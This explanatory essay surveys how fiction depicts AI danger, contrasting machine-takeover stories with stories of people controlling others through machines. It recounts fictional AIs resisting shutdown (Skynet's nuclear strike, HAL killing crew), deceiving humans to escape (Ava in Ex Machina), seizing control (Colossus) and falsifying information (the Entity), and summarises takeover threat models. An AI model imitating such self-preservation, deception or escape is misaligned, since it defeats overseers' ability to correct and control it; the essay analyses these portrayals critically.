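# How science fiction pictures AI danger: machine takeover and human control through machines

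## What are the two kinds of story about dangerous AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or making decisions. Science fiction has long featured AI, and many of its stories are about either machines taking over or people using machines to control others. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a ruling party watches people through screens in their homes and rewrites old newspapers to fit its current policy. Orwell's novel contains no AI in the modern sense, but people who worry about governments or companies using AI often cite it, just as people who worry about the machines themselves cite Skynet. David Sacks, a technology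 investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has contrasted the two pictures.

In a takeover story, an AI escapes human control and rules, enslaves or kills humanity. In a control story, a small group of people uses machines to control what others know, earn and do. The two differ in who holds power at the end and what becomes of everyone else. "The end" here means the state of affairs that the author warns of. The last scene can mislead, because in many films the heroes avert that state of affairs or later overthrow it, as the human resistance does in Cameron's.

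| Work | Who holds power | What becomes of everyone else | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, play by Karel Čapek (1920) | Robots, which a company made as workers | The robots kill every human but one | Takeover |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, novel by George Orwell (1949) | The Party's inner circle | They live under watch and must believe what the Party tells them | Control |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, film by Joseph Sargent (1970) | A defence computer | They obey, under threat of nuclear attack | Takeover |
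| *The Terminator*, film by James Cameron (1984) | Skynet | Most die in the war; machines hunt the survivors | Takeover |
| *The Matrix*, film by the Wachowskis (1999) | Machines | They lie in pods and take a simulation for the real world | Takeover |
| *The Circle*, novel by Dave Eggers (2013) | The heads of an internet company | They give up their privacy, and the company sees almost all they do | Control |
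| *Dune*, novels by Frank Herbert and his successors (from 1965) | Men who own thinking machines; in later books, the machines | They live as slaves until a revolt destroys the machines | Both |
| *Person of Interest*, television series by Jonathan Nolan (2011–2016) | The head of a private intelligence firm, then the AI that he switches on | The AI watches everyone and has people killed whom it rates as threats | Both |

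The answers to the two questions do not always pair up as expected. A machine rules in *Colossus*, but daily life under its cameras and orders is closer to life in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than to the war in Cameron's *The Terminator*. Some well-known works belong in neither group. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of a crew but rules nobody. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, machines hold the power and people live well. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) singles out these novels as the most sustained fictional treatment of government by benevolent AI. The second question is necessary because the first alone would group them with *The Terminator*.

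### Terms from the debate about real AI

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes both a narrow use of the term, for human extinction, and a broad one, for any large risk to the species, including AI. Most people who use the term about AI have something like a takeover in mind, but a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also count as permanently destroying humanity's prospects.

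Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a system need not hate anyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect the worst from a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability. They argue that most goals it might have would require a great deal of energy and computing equipment, which humans also need, and that once it was running nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself through a series of actions, such as running programs or using websites. For example, an agent might find a flight, fill in the forms and pay for it, where a chatbot would only recommend one. The existential-risk position, as the researchers Bareis and Ackerl describe it, extends this idea to systems that act on their own account, seek power and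 seize critical infrastructure.

Two more terms apply mainly to control stories. Technocracy is rule by technical experts, or by those who own and run the technical systems, in place of elected politicians. Power concentration here means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state, an economy or public information. Temporary influence doesn't count, such as that of a company whose popular product may give it a great deal of influence for only a few years.

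### Problem, cause, judgement and remedy

Besides showing a disaster, both kinds of story usually suggest who is to blame and what people should have done. Communication researchers call this framing. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, easier to notice and remember. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or several of these. His example was American news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and commended American support for the other side.

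Entman held that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes, and he drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Of those who read this version, 72% chose A. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

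In a takeover story, humanity loses control of a machine and, with it, of its own future. The cause is the machine's goals or nature and, behind that, the people who switched it on. People who discuss real AI also describe this cause in several ways. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of cause and effect. Four chains lead from machines that escape control to a hostile uprising. Five others start from the idea that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, have a body or resemble a human mind, so people fail to understand what comes to dominate them. Blame falls on the makers, for recklessness or pride, and often on the machine as an enemy, while the rest of humanity is on the same side. The remedy is to destroy the machine, contain it or never build it. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), people who warn of a real AI apocalypse propose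 a similar programme. They call for global containment and for technical alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the intended goals.

In a control story, the problem is that the machines work as their owners wish, so a few people can watch, inform, pay or punish everybody else with little effort. The cause is the owners' ambition and the lack of any court, election or rival strong enough to stop them. Blame falls on particular people, and humanity splits into rulers and ruled. The remedy is political, such as a privacy law, the break-up of a company or perhaps a revolt. Entman noted that a text need not perform all four functions, and Orwell's story, whose hero ends up loving the Party's leader, offers hardly any remedy.

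The two remedies can conflict. If the worry is a machine that escapes, it seems prudent to keep the most advanced systems in a few well-guarded places, but someone with the control story in mind will ask who guards them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a version of this objection. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and argues that fictions about AGI as a threat to survival also serve to justify concentrating control over it in a few hands. Reading the stories alone cannot establish this claim, because it concerns their political use. Entman likewise warned that detecting a frame in a text does not show that it influences what the audience thinks.

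### Four hopes, four fears

Both kinds of danger have a place, though not an equally clear one, in a wider map of what people imagine about AI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and arranged their contents as four hopes, each with a fear to match:

- Immortality is the hope that AI will bring much longer lives; the matching fear, inhumanity, is that people will lose their identity in the process.
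- Ease is the hope of a life free of work; obsolescence is the fear of becoming redundant.
- Gratification is the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires; alienation is the fear that people will then have no more use for one another.
- Dominance is the hope that AI will give power over others; uprising is the fear that it will turn against us.

Whether AI inspires hope or fear depends on who, if anyone, controls it. An army of robots reassures the side that commands it but terrifies everyone if nobody is in command. After four workshops with more than 150 experts, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, similarly concluded that whether people see AI as good or bad depends largely on how much control they think they have over it. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the workshops, also found that control and its loss were a recurring theme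 in films about AI. This agreement is weaker support for Cave and Dihal's view than it seems, because their research centre at Cambridge organised the workshops jointly with the Royal Society, and the participants discussed the same scheme of hopes and fears.

Takeover stories fall into the fourth pair. Somebody builds machines to gain dominance, and the machines rise up, as Skynet does after being built as a defence system. Rule by the people who own the machines is harder to place. It is a form of dominance, since some people gain power over others, but Cave and Dihal list dominance as a hope. It is a hope only for those who expect to be on top. The people under them have most to fear when the machines keep obeying orders, and none of the four fears describes this. Obsolescence and alienation cover parts of it, such as an employer replacing the whole workforce, but neither involves a ruler.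 Discussions of control therefore need to specify which humans have it.

One survey suggests that the British public has noticed the problem. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative online panel of 1,078 people how excited or concerned they were by one statement for each hope and fear. The statement for uprising, that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, concerned 45% and excited 7%. The statement for dominance, that AI might strengthen "our military power" with smarter weapons, concerned 34% and excited only 17%, although the researchers had classed it as a hope. They suggested that people might not identify with "their" military or might feel that they had no control over what it did.

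But this result is about weapons, and none of the eight statements described a government or company using AI to rule its own population. Some respondents raised a similar idea unprompted. Almost 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some explained that companies would go ahead whatever the individual thought, or that the government would decide and not the "man in street".

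### A study of 115 fictional AI systems

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, sorted fictional machines rather than ideas, which Cave and Dihal had sorted. They worked with seven members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and one writer) to choose 115 AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019. The experts looked for a range of periods and media, social impact and originality. Novels supplied 93 of the systems. By country, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States.

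The team then scored each AI on a five-step scale for nine features: friendliness to humans, generality (the range of things it can do), consciousness, acting as part of a crowd, connection to a network, language, learning, physical presence and human shape. An animal-shaped AI, for example, scored 0.25 out of 1 for human shape. Two experts did the scoring and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Finally, the researchers ran a cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, and divided the results into four groups.

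The Human type is the largest group, with 46 members that are conscious, fluent and human in shape, like Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy. The 26 Buddies, including HAL 9000, also have minds of their own, but most have the form of a tool or vehicle and work alongside a person. The 25 Infrastructure members are highly networked systems with a wide range of abilities and often less of a body. Their most common job is managing a facility, and none dates from before 1970. The remaining 18 are Machines, which have little or no consciousness and do one job inflexibly, sometimes with harmful results.

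Skynet belongs to the Infrastructure group, but so do many far gentler systems. The group's average friendliness score is 0.82, almost the same as the Human type's 0.84. These scores suggest that a powerful, networked AI in fiction is not necessarily an enemy. They do not show that takeover is rare in fiction, because the experts picked the systems for variety rather than at random, and Osawa and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards Japanese and American works.

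They contain much less about control stories. No feature records who owns an AI or gives it orders. The researchers considered scoring how independent an AI is of humans and how many people or organisations had a part in making it, but decided that neither score suited a numerical scale, and neither helped to separate the groups. They come closest to the subject in their discussion of *Beatless*, a novel by Satoshi Hase, a co-author of the paper. In the novel, AI runs as part of the infrastructure, monitors and predicts what people do, and influences them through a humanlike interface. Osawa and colleagues treat who is responsible for its decisions as a central question.

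Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio have argued that this kind of omission also distorts discussion of real AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises them as saying that the term "AI system" should cover the human actors as well as the computers and software, and that people who debate AI risk can mistake the autonomy of those humans, which drives the harm, for autonomy in the machine.

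## How did machine takeover become the standard picture?

Early takeover stories included the human actors whom Johnson and Verdicchio want to put back into the discussion of AI. In most of the famous ones, somebody builds the machine for profit or war, and somebody ignores a warning. In little more than a century, the machine in these stories changed from a species that surpasses its keepers to a workforce, and then to a computer with access to nuclear weapons. By 1970, writers had invented nearly every part of the plot people now call "Skynet".

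### Machines as a species and as a workforce

Stories about artificial servants are much older than computers. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges golden handmaidens to help him in his workshop. The idea that an artificial creature might displace humanity came much later. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to make a mate for his creature because their descendants might endanger the human species. That creature is made of flesh, but Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand, had a similar thought about machines.

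Butler obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In June 1863, he published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He describes machines as a new kingdom of life that developed from the lever, as animals developed from simpler forms. He argues that machines improve far faster than animals, and that people keep making them better able to regulate themselves, an ability that will serve machines as intellect has served humanity. He predicts that humans will eventually be the inferior race.

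Butler imagines machines free of ambition, greed and guilt. He expects them to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines will need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. They gain power simply because their owners look after them well. Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and says that if this is impossible, humanity's servitude has already begun.

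In a later preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled that this letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Erewhon is a country that destroyed its machines after reading a learned treatise against them. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, not any machine that already exists. A later chapter, *The Machines*, gives the case for doing nothing. It argues that the change will be too slow for anyone to notice, that people and machines will never fight a battle, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. The treatise's writer finds this future disgusting and asks his country to destroy everything invented in the previous three hundred years.

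One Erewhonian argues in a serious reply that machines are extra limbs, so a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. But he adds that only millionaires have a full set of these limbs. Leading bankers and merchants can send a message across the country in a second, while the poor wait days or weeks for the same news. Butler's book therefore already contains a rough version of the complaint found in the control story, as well as the argument for takeover.

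It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since the letter also looks forward to a "fertile union between two steam engines". The mathematician Alan Turing nevertheless cited *Erewhon* in 1951, when he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Butler's change takes thousands of years and needs no violence. Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* turned it into a workers' revolution that takes little more than a decade. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. The Robots are artificial people that a company sells as cheap labour. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, so factories must buy Robots or close. Domin, the general manager, sincerely hopes to free humanity from drudgery.

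The Robots gain power through a series of ordinary purchases. When American workmen smash the Robots that have taken their jobs, people give the Robots firearms to use against the workmen. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers, and Robot troops kill more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Meanwhile, women stop having children. Universities petition the company to limit Robot production, but its shareholders refuse and governments ask for more for their armies. Even after the first news of a revolt, Domin plans to open a factory in every country to make Robots that differ in colour and language, so that they will hate one another and never unite against humans.

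He is too late, because a manifesto has ordered the Robots to kill all mankind, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work. Their leader, Radius, has already told Domin's wife Helena that he wants no master and wishes to be "master over people".

In Čapek's play, the characters argue over who is to blame while the Robots surround the house. Alquist, the company's builder, blames everyone present, including himself, for seeking profit and progress. Dr Gall, a scientist, confesses that he secretly made some Robots more irritable and more human. Helena says she asked him to, hoping that Robots with souls would not hate people. Busman, who keeps the accounts, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred Robots, about one in a million, which is too few to matter much. He blames the number of Robots, which he says was decided by customer demand, not management. If he is right,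 humanity could have lost even if no scientist had made a mistake. The Robots spare only Alquist, who, as Seton Hill University's *RUR* notes, is the one man at the factory who still works with his hands.

### Asimov's objection

Science fiction writers soon made a habit of this plot. Isaac Asimov, who started reading science fiction in the 1930s, wrote in a passage reproduced by the University of Michigan that, under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum, story after story showed robots being created and destroying their creator. He "quickly grew tired of this dull hundred-times-told tale". He called the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex. An essay from Aberystwyth University describes the religious moral that he disliked: only God can make a living soul, so anyone who competes with God deserves to die.

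According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Asimov argued that people put safeguards on everything they build, from stairs to steam engines, so they would put them in robots too. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which Gizmodo reprints. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov worked the laws out with his editor, John W. Campbell. According to Kirkus Reviews, the first appeared in the story "Liar!" in May 1941 and all three in "Runaround" in March 1942.

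The laws did not remove danger from the stories. In "Runaround", a robot moves in a loop because two of the laws conflict, as Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Runaround* explains. Kanta Dihal, one of the University of Cambridge researchers, calls the laws a storytelling device and says there would be no story if they worked perfectly.

Asimov's laws of robotics changed the kind of takeover that writers could imagine, because a machine might now take charge by obeying people rather than revolting. In his "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines rule the Earth, and EBSCO describes them as preventing human conflicts while making themselves indispensable. They act to keep humanity from harm, and they have power because people let them manage the world economy. Asimov's heroine thinks this may be wonderful. Jack Williamson had been gloomier in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots have orders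 to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid almost every activity and drug those who object.

### Computers in charge of weapons

In the 1960s the threatening machine was more and more often a computer without a body. It could be dangerous without an army of its own if people had already connected it to theirs. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Soviet and Chinese military computers merge into one mind, which kills everyone on Earth except five people whom it keeps to torture. Skynet, which appeared 17 years later in *The Terminator*, is similar but far less malicious.

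HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), wants to complete a mission to Jupiter and keep working, not to rule. The mission's planners have put it in charge of the whole ship, including life support for three hibernating crew members. They have also told it the purpose of the voyage, which they have hidden from the two astronauts who are awake. When HAL reports a fault that nobody can find, the two men shut themselves in a small craft to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them and the three sleepers before the survivor, Dave Bowman, removes its memory. Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel attributes HAL's breakdown to the strain of keeping a secret, while the film leaves the cause more open. Later takeover films borrowed the scene in which a machine discovers that people have decided to switch it off.

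Two years later, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* gave such a computer control of the American nuclear arsenal. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can interfere with it. The President proudly announces on live television that it will make defence decisions without human emotion. The government hands over control voluntarily, and the computer's protections also prevent the government from taking it back.

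Colossus pursues the goal its makers gave it, an end to war. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the line, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link while the missiles are in the air. Colossus shoots down the Soviet missile, but it is too late to stop the American one, which destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. Technicians later try to disarm the missiles under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus notices and detonates two warheads in their silos.

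But Colossus does not want to exterminate humanity. In its final broadcast it offers people a choice between peace under its authority and "the peace of unburied death". It promises to deal with famine, overpopulation and disease as well as war, and has already ordered a larger successor to be built on Crete, whose inhabitants must leave. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it in time, and he answers "Never". The film therefore ends with a working government that has a programme and the means to carry it out. The harm Forbin objects to is the loss of freedom, though the word "takeover" alone might suggest mass death. If Colossus keeps its promises, most people may even live longer than before.

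*WarGames*, John Badham's 1983 film, shows in more detail why an armed force might give a computer this much power. In the opening scene, a missile officer refuses to turn his launch key, not knowing the order is a drill. Many other crews fail the same test. A civilian engineer, McKittrick, uses the results to persuade the military to replace the crews with a computer called WOPR, which has spent years simulating nuclear war. A teenager, David Lightman, then breaks into WOPR by telephone while looking for computer games and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War.

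WOPR tries to win and does not distinguish a game from a war. It shows the officers a false Soviet attack and searches for the real launch codes. David and the computer's original programmer stop it by having it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then runs through every nuclear strategy and gives up. President Reagan saw the film within days of its release.

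### The Skynet plot, step by step

*The Terminator* (1984) spends little time on how the disaster began. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells a police psychologist that his enemy is a computer defence system that Cyberdyne Systems built for SAC-NORAD. The name combines two real commands, the Strategic Air Command, which ran American nuclear bombers and missiles, and the joint American and Canadian air defence headquarters. Reese says the military trusted the new computers "to run it all". The system then decided that all humans were a threat, including those on its own side, and chose extermination "in a microsecond".

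*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) fills in the rest, mostly through a Terminator that the human resistance has reprogrammed:

1. Cyberdyne recovers a damaged chip and an arm from the Terminator destroyed in the first film. Miles Dyson, its director of special projects, uses them to develop a new kind of processor.
2. Within three years Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computer systems. The air force fits its computers to all stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and with a perfect record.
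3. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet. The system goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes human decisions out of strategic defence.
4. Skynet learns very quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August.
5. Its operators panic and try to shut it down.
6. Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States. Three billion people die.

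Skynet does nothing wrong in the first half of this list, and it does not exist until the third step. The decisions come from a contractor with a good product, an air force pleased with its bombers and a legislature that provides the money. Skynet does not need robot soldiers to win, because it can use the missiles that two governments have built and aimed, along with their standing plans to retaliate. It uses armies of machines afterwards, against the survivors.

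The two films give Skynet slightly different motives. In the first, Reese says Skynet passed judgement on the whole human race, while in the second it acts to stay switched on after its operators try to shut it down. *Terminator 2* also deals more with who is to blame. The reprogrammed Terminator names Dyson as the man most directly responsible, and Sarah Connor, the heroine, compares him with the men who built the hydrogen bomb. Dyson protests that he could not have known. Once he believes her, he joins a raid on his company's offices to destroy his own laboratory, years before there is a Skynet to fight, and dies there.

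The plot does reduce human responsibility in one way, because Cyberdyne's breakthrough comes from a chip that Skynet will send back through time, so nobody quite invents it. Later sequels spread the responsibility further by changing the machine's origin. In *Terminator 3* (2003), a research division of the air force develops Skynet, and a general connects it to the defence network to remove a computer virus, which turns out to be Skynet. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system that the public is eager to install. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but a cyberwarfare program called Legion destroys civilisation instead.

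In everyday use, people apply "Skynet" to a machine that wakes up and attacks, and they seldom mention Cyberdyne, Dyson, the air force or the funding bill. In Entman's terms, the shorthand keeps the culprit but drops most of the cause. The obvious remedy is then to fight the machine or unplug it, which the operators in the story try too late.

### Hidden rule, escape and false information

Later films kept the machine as the enemy but changed its methods. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines draw heat and electricity from human bodies and keep the minds busy with a simulation of 1999. Most captives cannot resist, because they do not know that anyone rules them. Orwell's Party also seeks to control what people believe, but in *The Matrix* no human benefits from the control. Morpheus, who leads a band of rebels, explains that humanity celebrated its own brilliance when it created AI, and that a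 war followed. He does not know who struck first, only that humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated films, adds that robots began as servants, built a successful state and applied to join the United Nations, which rejected them.

*Ex Machina* (2014), by Alex Garland, confines the takeover story to one house. Nathan, who owns the world's most popular search engine, has built a robot called Ava and used people's searches and their phones' cameras and microphones to teach her how humans think and express themselves. He invites one of his programmers, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava wants to get out but has no weapons and no network to seize, so she persuades Caleb that she cares for him, and he alters the locks. She then kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb shut in. Like HAL, she rules nobody, and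 the film ends before we learn what she will do outside. Nathan let her escape unusually directly, since his real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out.

The most recent of these machines is the Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). It develops from an American cyberweapon that sabotages a Russian submarine and then goes beyond its instructions. In the second film, the hero, Ethan Hunt, is partly to blame, because the code grew out of a weapon he once stole to save his wife. The Entity gains power by recruiting human followers and by falsifying digital information, so that spies and governments cannot trust their screens. In the second film it takes over the nuclear arsenals one country at a time, planning to destroy humanity and survive in a protected data store. For much of the first film, governments want to own the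 Entity more than they want to destroy it, since its owner could decide what everyone else believes, but Hunt trusts none of them with it.

### Why "Skynet" became the shorthand

The name Skynet is older than the film. Britain launched its first Skynet military communications satellite in 1969, though Cameron need not have taken the name from it. It is hard to say when people began using the word for dangerous AI in general, but the researchers Watts and Bode, whom Curtin quotes in *Apocalypse Delayed*, call references to the franchise ubiquitous in both the study and the popular imagination of autonomous weapons. The journalist Sam Shead has complained that news outlets often illustrate stories about modest advances in AI with stills from the films.

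Explanations of why this happened are mostly inference. The most common one points to the Cold War, when computer errors caused well-documented false alarms. In November 1979, a training scenario on the American warning system's live computers looked like a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused more false alarms. Newspapers reported these incidents, so audiences in 1983 and 1984 had some reason to take the idea of a nuclear war started by computers seriously. This doesn't show that the fear of such a war inspired *The Terminator* or made it successful. Cameron has said the idea came from a dream he had during a fever in Rome, in which a metal skeleton came out of a fire.

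The Cold War alone evidently does not explain why Skynet became the standard picture. *Colossus* and *WarGames* also put a computer in charge of American missiles, and *WarGames* was a great popular success only a year before Cameron's film, but few people now warn of "another WOPR". WOPR learns that nuclear war cannot be won and stops, whereas Skynet never gives up, and it sends a killer who looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger and has a steel skull under the skin. Skynet itself hardly appears on screen before *Terminator Salvation* (2009), so the pictures that newspapers print show one of its weapons. Sequels then repeated the name to new audiences for 35 years. This comparison covers only three films, and their budgets, stars and marketing differed too.

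The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more general reason. He argues that people find a future more believable if it would make a good plot, and he calls this good-story bias. A long war with a recognisable enemy makes a better film than Butler's slow domestication, in which nobody fights and most people are content.

Curtin holds *Terminator 2* mainly responsible for making machine takeover the standard picture of AI danger. Curtin argues that viewers remembered the apocalypse better than the friendly Terminator who learns not to kill, and that the film's exaggerations have made it harder for experts to give a sober account of AI. This is a plausible reading of the film, but the claim about viewers remains a guess, because the evidence for it is critics' remarks and a poll on attitudes to AI that did not measure the effect of seeing the film.

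## What do stories of human control through machines say?

In the early 1930s, a movement in the United States and Canada campaigned for technocracy, with engineers in charge and a central record of everything people bought. Its members expected this to give everyone a large, equal income and early retirement. Writers of control stories imagine similar arrangements as nightmares. Their stories fall into four kinds, depending on who is in charge: a state controls what people accept as true, managers and engineers control work, corporations control knowledge and goods, or the owners of automation control income.

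### Howard Scott's Technocracy

William H. Smyth, a Californian engineer, invented the word "technocracy" in 1919 to mean government by the people, with scientists and engineers as their servants. In the same year Howard Scott, who had learned engineering on construction sites, founded a group in New York to measure how much energy North American industry used. The group broke up in 1921 with the survey unfinished, but the Great Depression brought Scott a new audience. In 1932 he and Walter Rautenstrauch, an engineering professor at Columbia University, formed the Committee on Technocracy, and for a few months newspapers gave technocracy more attention than any other plan for ending the Depression. Interest collapsed after Scott gave a muddled address on national radio on 13 January 1933. The committee split that month, and Scott carried on with an organisation called Technocracy Inc.

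Its textbook, Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), names no author, though the geologist M. King Hubbert is credited with much of it. Lesson 21, reproduced in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), begins by arguing that machines had started to raise output while reducing hours of work, so hourly wages could no longer distribute everything that factories made. The technocrats wanted to abolish money because people can save it, steal it or offer it as a bribe, and those best at accumulating it can eventually buy control of society.

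The planners would count energy instead. They would decide how much the continent could use over two years, subtract what roads, schools, hospitals and other shared services needed, and divide the rest equally among all adults. Each adult would receive their share as certificates that nobody else could use and that expired after the two years. Buying a pair of shoes would use up certificates for the energy that went into making them. Most people would work only from the age of 25 to 45.

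Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938) shows a used certificate with codes for the customer and his purchase. He was born in the St Louis district and works in the Cleveland district, where he is number 11 of 22 blowing-engine operators at a blast furnace. At 9:05 pm on 24 July he bought a pair of men's low shoes, size 11, width E, for 23 of his remaining 13,090 units. Photoelectric machines would read the certificates and total purchases across the continent almost at once, so that factories could keep up with what people used. The pamphlet lists, as one of several useful checks, that "an individual's movements may be traced by his purchases".

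Citizens would not elect the planners. The textbook cites the Bell Telephone system, with its 300,000 technical staff, as proof that a huge organisation runs well when people who understand a job appoint the person who does it. The whole continent would run the same way, with about 90 branches of industry and services. About 100 people, mostly the heads of these branches, would form a Continental Control and choose a director from among themselves. He would serve until retirement unless two-thirds of them removed him. There would be one police force and no juries. Citizens would express their wishes through what they bought, which Technocracy Inc. described as a continuous mandate that needed no representatives or referendums.

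The technocrats had objected that money gives control to a few people, yet they then proposed that about 100 people run a continent. They saw no danger in this because they thought running a society was a technical question that experiments could settle. Experiments may settle questions about a telephone circuit, but it is much less plausible that they could settle how much energy should go to hospitals and how much to shoes, since people can want different things even when they agree on the facts.

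The technocrats had little idea how to get into power. According to Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course*, a trained and disciplined mass movement would take over once the price system could no longer function. Members predicted that the price system would collapse in 1937, and later predicted that it would collapse before 1940. The historian William Akin blames the movement's decline on its lack of a workable political strategy, while others think that President Roosevelt's New Deal made the movement seem unnecessary.

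### Wells's World Brain

Central records could also serve a more generous purpose, such as education. In *World Brain*, H. G. Wells (1937) proposed a Permanent World Encyclopaedia. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and microfilm would let a student anywhere project an exact copy of a rare book or picture on a screen. Wells wanted complete duplicates in places as far apart as Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, so that no war or accident could destroy the collection. Editors and teachers would use it to prepare summaries for schools and homes. He hoped the encyclopaedia would create a shared understanding, or "common ideology", that would gradually dissolve the conflicts between nations.

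Wells's records would describe the world and be open to anyone, whereas the technocrats' records would describe each customer. Wells leaves the choice of what goes into the summaries to "competent editors", but does not explain who would appoint them. In a lecture the year before, he had admitted that the project's early promoters might try to "make a group or a gang of it", but he thought that recognising the danger was halfway to averting it. Alex Wright is less confident. In *H. G. Wells’s World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker*, he argues that once people take coherence for consensus, and consensus for truth, "the line between coordination and control begins to blur". Wells's plan would become a control story only if the editors wanted to deceive people and nobody could check their summaries against another source.

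### The state controls truth

In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the government edits old newspapers to deceive people. Winston Smith works in the Records Department of the Ministry of Truth, where his orders arrive by pneumatic tube. One order concerns a government promise not to cut the chocolate ration, which is about to fall from 30 grams to 20. Using a machine that turns speech into writing, Winston replaces the promise with a warning that the ration might be cut. Other staff reprint the newspaper with his change and destroy the original copies. Soon afterwards, a broadcast reports that crowds have thanked Big Brother, the Party's leader, for raising the ration to 20 grams. Winston's colleagues accept this, and he wonders whether he is the only person with a memory.

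A large staff of skilled clerks does most of the forgery by hand. Winston enjoys the harder assignments, such as inventing a dead war hero to replace a man the Party has erased. Machines do more of the work in producing entertainment. Winston's lover Julia looks after one of the machines that write cheap novels, and a device called the versificator composes popular songs without human help. Winston hears a washerwoman sing one of these songs with so much feeling that he almost likes it.

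The telescreen in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* shows programmes and watches the room at the same time, and an ordinary Party member cannot turn it off. Nobody knows when the Thought Police are looking, so people behave as if they always are. A forbidden book that Winston reads attributes the Party's success partly to the telescreen, because earlier tyrants could not watch their citizens all day. The same book describes the new ruling class as bureaucrats, scientists, technicians, publicity experts and similar professionals. They are much like the people Scott wanted in charge, but O'Brien, a senior official, tells Winston that the Party seeks power only for its own sake.

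The Party's inner circle is less than 2% of the population. It watches the Party's junior members most closely and leaves the "proles", about 85% of the people, largely alone. Most proles have no telescreen. Poverty, beer, the lottery and machine-made songs keep them quiet, and the police remove the few who might cause trouble. Winston believes that any hope of revolt lies with the proles, but in the novel they never rebel. His resistance consists of a diary, a love affair and an oath to a secret brotherhood. O'Brien, who recruits him, turns out to work for the Thought Police, and tortures him until he betrays Julia and loves Big Brother.

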